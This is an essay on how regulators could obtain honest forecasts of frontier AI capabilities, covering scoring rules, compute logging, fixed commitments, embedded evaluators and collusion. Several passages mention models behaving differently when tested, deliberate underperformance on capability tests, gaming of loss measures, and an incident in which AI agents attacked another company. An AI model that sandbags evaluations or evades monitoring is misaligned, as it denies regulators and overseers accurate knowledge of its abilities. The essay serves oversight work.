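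Statements about the present don't get this protection, even when a listed company makes them. A company that says it will have an automated research intern by September is making a forecast, but if it says it already has one, it is stating a fact that investors can challenge if the system does not exist. Executives who want to sound optimistic therefore take less legal risk by talking about next year's model than by exaggerating what this year's can do.

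## How a regulator could ask AI developers for forecasts

Existing laws and codes either don't ask AI developers for forecasts or give them little reason to be honest. A regulator that wanted better forecasts would have to decide what to ask, whether to reward accuracy, how to use the answers and how to check them. The EU's requirement is too new to show what works, so regulators have to infer most of the design from theory and from other industries. In late 2026, however, developers and researchers published proposals for several parts of the design.

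### Asking about a result that outsiders can measure

If a regulator asks when a company's models will become dangerous at hacking, the company can decide what counts as dangerous and what to assume about the future. The regulator could ask a more exact question, such as, "Suppose you use the computing power in your current plan and no new rules restrict you. How likely is it that by the end of 2027 an outside evaluator will find that one of your models, released or not, can solve half of a secret set of hacking challenges?"

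The stated conditions stop a developer from blaming a wrong forecast on a chip shortage or a new law, but someone has to check whether those conditions held. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log what they use their computing power for and publish the totals. In their example, research to make models more capable takes 66% of a company's computing power in normal times and 20% during an agreed slowdown. They warn that companies could cheat a basic version of the system, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. With an error of that size, a regulator could distinguish 66% from 20%, but not 66% from 63%.

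Conditions also let a developer void a forecast that is about to prove wrong by changing how it uses its computing power. To prevent this, the regulator could ask for separate forecasts at several levels of computing power and score the one for the level closest to what the developer actually used.

Another drawback of the "no new rules" condition is that nobody can score a forecast alarming enough to make the regulator impose limits. Over time, most of the scored forecasts would be reassuring ones.

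Computing power also explains less of AI progress than many outsiders assumed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that people outside the company overestimate how much computing power Claude models need. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. The commenter Vladimir Nesov noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion started by backslashN (2026), that the company's largest models may have used more.

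If outsiders believed a model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations when it took 0.8 × 10²⁶, they would expect a developer limited to 10²⁶ to need years of algorithmic progress to match it. In fact, that developer could match it now if its algorithms were equally good. A regulator would therefore also have to ask what algorithmic progress each forecast assumes. Operation counts also affect which companies should have to forecast. McCandlish said that since June Anthropic had recommended regulating large developers' models from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the earlier threshold, although this would probably bring more of its own models under the rules.

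### Choosing a measure

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the *pretraining loss* of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the same data for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can help forecast how strong a model will be after this first stage. Developers therefore already have a basis for internal forecasts that a regulator could ask to see.

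However, Kaplan sees drawbacks in using loss to set limits. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model skills like writing code and solving science problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. A perfect forecast of loss would have missed nearly all the progress between them.

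A regulator could ask developers when a model will pass a fixed test of a dangerous task, instead of asking for a capability score. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so a ten-point gain may be a big improvement at one end of the scale and a small one at the other. Asking for a date partly avoids this problem because the forecast is in months. But the regulator must still choose a test that shows real danger, and evaluators must be able to repeat it in the same way years later.

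Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. A regulator could compare these measurements with a developer's forecasts. If the share of the developer's AI research performed by AI jumped from 30% to 60% and its forecast stayed the same, the regulator would have a good reason to ask why.

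### What a payment would reward

Suppose the regulator rewards accuracy. A developer forecasts that it will reach a risk tier in r months, and an evaluator confirms after x months that it has. One rule of the general form that Bacon and colleagues use awards 2xr − r² points. If the developer expects x to be 12, its expected score is 144 if it reports 12 and 108 if it reports 6 or 18.

This rule never rewards reaching the tier sooner, because each month that passes adds 2r points, where r is the forecast in months. If the regulator also deducted 48 points a month, reaching the tier sooner would earn more points whenever the forecast was below 24 months.

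| Evaluator confirms the tier, after a forecast of 12 months | Score under 2xr − r² | Score with 48 points a month deducted |
|---|---|---|
| Month 9 | 72 | −360 |
| Month 12 | 144 | −432 |
| Month 15 | 216 | −504 |

With the deduction, a developer gains 72 points by reaching the tier three months early, so the regulator rewards it for racing. Without the deduction, the developer gains 72 points if confirmation comes three months late. The regulator might welcome a real delay, which would leave more time to prepare safeguards. But the developer can earn the same points by reaching the tier in month 12 and delaying the decisive test until month 15. If it plans this from the start, it can forecast 15 months, score 225 and appear to have made a perfect forecast.

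Bacon and colleagues prevent this kind of pretence by ensuring that forecasters never gain by delaying, which suits a software project but would encourage an AI developer to race. A regulator that pays for accuracy has to reward either speed or delay, because no strictly proper scoring rule is neutral between them. Rewarding delay seems less dangerous, provided evaluators can test unreleased models without waiting for the developer's permission.

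The rule also asks for an average, which can mislead. If a developer thinks it is equally likely to reach the tier in month 6 or not within two years, and the regulator counts the second case as 24 months, its best forecast is 15 months, even though it doesn't expect to reach the tier anywhere near month 15. The regulator would learn more by asking for the probability of reaching the tier by each of several dates.

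An obvious objection is that the payments would be tiny compared with the commercial stakes. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At $10,000 a point, misreporting by six months would cost a developer $360,000, about what Anthropic spent every five minutes that quarter.

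Larger payments would give a company a stronger motive to hide results. For the same lie to cost $100 million, each point would have to be worth about $2.8 million, and hiding the tier for three months would then earn the company about $200 million. A company that spends $10 billion a quarter is unlikely to delay its research for that sum, but it could put off a test at almost no cost.

Forecasts improved at the drug company in Scheele's pilot, where less than 1% of salary depended on accuracy and managers had to discuss their errors with their boss. This is some evidence that small rewards can work, but the discussions may also have helped, and a regulator could copy them without paying anything. It could publish each developer's record and require executives to explain large errors. It could fine developers only for forecasts that contradict what they believed. For example, a developer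 would be fined if it expected to reach the tier in six months but reported 18, but not if it sincerely expected 18 months and got there in six.

### What the regulator does with the answer

The consequences of a forecast give a developer its main reason to misreport. Suppose the regulator demands stricter security from any developer that forecasts reaching a tier within 12 months. A developer that expects to take 12 months can avoid the demand by reporting 13. Under the first payment rule, this lowers its expected score only from 144 to 143.

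The regulator could instead tie the demand to a measured result. Pachocki has proposed something similar, in which developers would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Under such a *fixed commitment*, a developer can't postpone its obligations by forecasting a late date. The regulator could use forecasts to prepare for when developers reach a limit.

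Under a fixed commitment, a developer has an incentive to game the measurement instead of the forecast. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, because it would treat every text containing a Z as impossible. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones unless they read the training code and data. Larsen and colleagues still support limiting pre-training perplexity, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance.

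They also warn that developers could keep inventing better algorithms that a limit stops them from using. If the limit ended, models might then improve very quickly. The regulator couldn't learn about this build-up from a developer's honest forecast that it will stay below the limit for a year. It would also have to ask how soon the developer would reach the next tier if the limit ended tomorrow. The regulator couldn't score the answer while the limit stayed in place, but it could compare the answer with results from the developer's smaller experiments.

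The regulator could instead promise not to use a forecast against the developer that made it for a set period, such as a year. During that time, it might use the forecast only to plan its own hiring and testing. That would encourage honesty if developers believed the promise. But if a developer forecast that it would have a dangerous model in three months, few governments would wait until nine months after the model arrived to act. Developers could foresee this, so the promise would be least believable for forecasts of imminent danger, which matter most.

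The EU's Signatory Taskforce has discussed anonymised pooling, which protects developers without a promise of this kind but prevents the regulator from scoring them individually. A statistical office could partly solve this by collecting named forecasts, passing on only the pooled figures, and releasing each developer's score once the result was known. Until then, the regulator would not know which developer was closest to the tier, although with so few developers it might still guess who had made an unusually early forecast.

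Fixed commitments are the best basis for restrictions because they let a regulator act on a particular developer without relying on its forecast. They work only if someone outside the company can see what its models can do.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, two developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The company wants evaluators to know more of what it knows about its systems, the private information that a regulator lacks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

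In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which is close to what a forecaster needs to know. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions affected its findings. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with full access might have remained uncertain.

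A regulator could require an unredacted copy for itself, since details that would help a competitor can be shared with officials who are bound to protect them.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. Their assignments mostly concern whether models behave as intended and whether monitors catch misbehaviour, rather than when models will become more capable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own behaviour tests.

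If evaluators also checked forecasts, the terms governing what they can publish would matter a lot. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Suppose an engineer told an evaluator that the team expected to reach the next tier by March, while the company's official forecast was December. Under these terms, the evaluator could publish the earlier date only with the company's formal confirmation or independent evidence.

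Some researchers consider the access too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. Those messages would help in checking forecasts because they show what staff expected before anyone asked them for an official date. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

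Governments have not settled the rules either. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 on questions such as what embedded evaluators should see and when a company may delay their reports. The six companies that promised the White House they would hire outside auditors set no date for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

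### Internal plans and protected staff

A developer that gives the regulator a late date may still plan for an early one when it reserves chips, schedules security work and decides how many people to hire. Evaluators could compare these plans with the official forecast, much as a head office can compare a division's profit forecast with its revenue and cost forecasts.

A mismatch would not prove dishonesty. A careful company might finish its security work in six months because it saw a 20% chance of reaching the tier by then, even if it thought 18 months was most likely. This is another reason to ask for probabilities instead of a single date. Fining companies for contradictions would also tempt executives to keep awkward estimates out of writing. They would still have to write some estimates down, because a company can't coordinate thousands of chips and hundreds of researchers by word of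 mouth.

Employees could fill some of the gaps. An evaluator could ask 20 researchers separately for their forecasts and give the regulator only the range and the median. If their median was eight months and the company's official forecast was 18, the company would have to explain the difference. But researchers would answer candidly only if they felt safe doing so.

The terms of OpenAI's pilot make it hard for some staff to speak candidly. NPR reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer without that approval therefore could not tell them in confidence that the date in the official forecast was too late. Von Arx thinks employee interviews are important because they show evaluators what they are missing.

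An employee who isn't sure what they may tell an evaluator also has a strong reason to say nothing. A regulator could reduce that uncertainty by defining in advance what information staff may share, with whom, and how to protect trade secrets. The company could still discipline people who leaked material outside those rules.

### Tests that understate what a model can do

A forecast about a test result is only as good as the test. A developer that wants to seem further from a tier can test its models lightly, or train them to refuse the tasks in the test. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason why testing only the final version before release isn't enough. Apollo also argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging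 Face incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked another AI company, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Suppose a model attempts 100 hacking challenges, solves 40, refuses 15 and fails the rest, and a capability tier begins at 50. The model scores 40 and falls below the tier if evaluators count refusals as failures, but scores 55 and reaches it if they count refusals as successes. According to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026), OpenAI chose the second method for GPT-6 Astra because it would rather overestimate a model's capability than miss it. Martino Lena considers the choice defensible but wants the AI Office to keep a public list of where developers make such judgements, so that outsiders can compare and challenge them.

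If refusals count as successes, a developer can't delay the tier by training its model to refuse. But a weak model that refused everything would score 100, so evaluators also need a version with little or no training to refuse. Larsen and colleagues suggest an extra round of training to bring out abilities a company has deliberately hidden. Evaluators could also compare test scores with what the company's own staff use the model for. If a model fails simple hacking challenges in a test but regularly finds serious flaws in the company's software, its test score is probably too low.

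A measure that combines many tests is harder to manipulate by cheating on just one. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose a single capability measure for the EU based on varied benchmarks. They recommend updating the method every six months and discuss ways to stop companies from underperforming on purpose. Frequent updates keep the tests relevant but complicate forecasting, because a developer asked to predict a result in 18 months could face a test that has changed three times. The regulator could avoid this by keeping a sealed copy of the original test for scoring.

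### Forecasts from outside

Independent forecasters can give the regulator a figure that the developer did not influence. They can draw the baselines they need from public data. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. It also found a 40% acceleration, starting in October 2024, in METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete.

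The choice of baseline can change a forecast considerably. Progress that would have taken 24 months at the old pace takes about 13 months if the pace rises by 90%, and about 17 if it rises by 40%. A developer that wanted a late date could cite the slower trend and sound reasonable.

Outsiders also see progress late. Kaplan's charts included three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). An independent forecaster who relied on released models would have started from a point Anthropic had already passed.

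Independent forecasts are therefore more useful for deciding which developers to question than for judging who is right. If independent forecasters expected a tier to be reached in 10 months and a developer said 24, the regulator could ask evaluators to look at that developer's plans first. It could also give a few independent forecasters confidential access to the same evidence. This would make the arrangement more like Hudson's scheme, which scores two forecasters against each other and works only when both know the same things.

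### Collusion, competition law and honest mistakes

Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so they could easily agree to forecast late dates. Suppose five developers expect to reach a tier in 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 months, and each adds six months to its forecast. The median rises from 10 to 16 months, but no developer stands out. 财联社's *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026) reports that Anthropic has already talked with OpenAI about the pace of frontier development. These talks are not evidence of collusion, and companies could hardly agree on common safety limits without talking.

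An outside baseline would help to reveal such a shared bias. A developer may also have a reason to warn the regulator early even if its rivals do not. If it has finished the safeguards for the next tier and they have not, the warning could hold them back more than it holds back the developer. Honda was in a similar position when it showed that its engine could meet emissions limits that larger car makers called impossible.

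Sharing forecasts among developers raises a competition-law concern, because a forecast can reveal when a rival plans to launch its next model. Competition authorities are often suspicious when rivals exchange future plans, even for a good purpose. The regulator could collect forecasts separately and return only pooled figures, but pooling gives little protection in a small group. If two developers contribute and the average is nine months, the one that forecast six months can work out that the other forecast twelve. The regulator could wait until more developers had contributed, publish only broad ranges, or keep the results to itself. The regulator would be wise to ask the competition authority before starting.

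Even an honest developer's forecast can be badly wrong. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Suppose that in January 2026 a developer with the same trend believed it would reach a tier once its loss had fallen by another 0.1. By extending the old trend, it would have forecast that this would take about four and a half years. At the new pace, it would take less than eight months.

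Rewarding honesty would not have prevented that mistake, but frequent updates would have limited the damage. A regulator could require developers to state the trend behind each forecast and to submit a new forecast within weeks if the trend broke. Developers would still have to judge when a trend had really broken. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes partly from how the company measured it, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used little test data.
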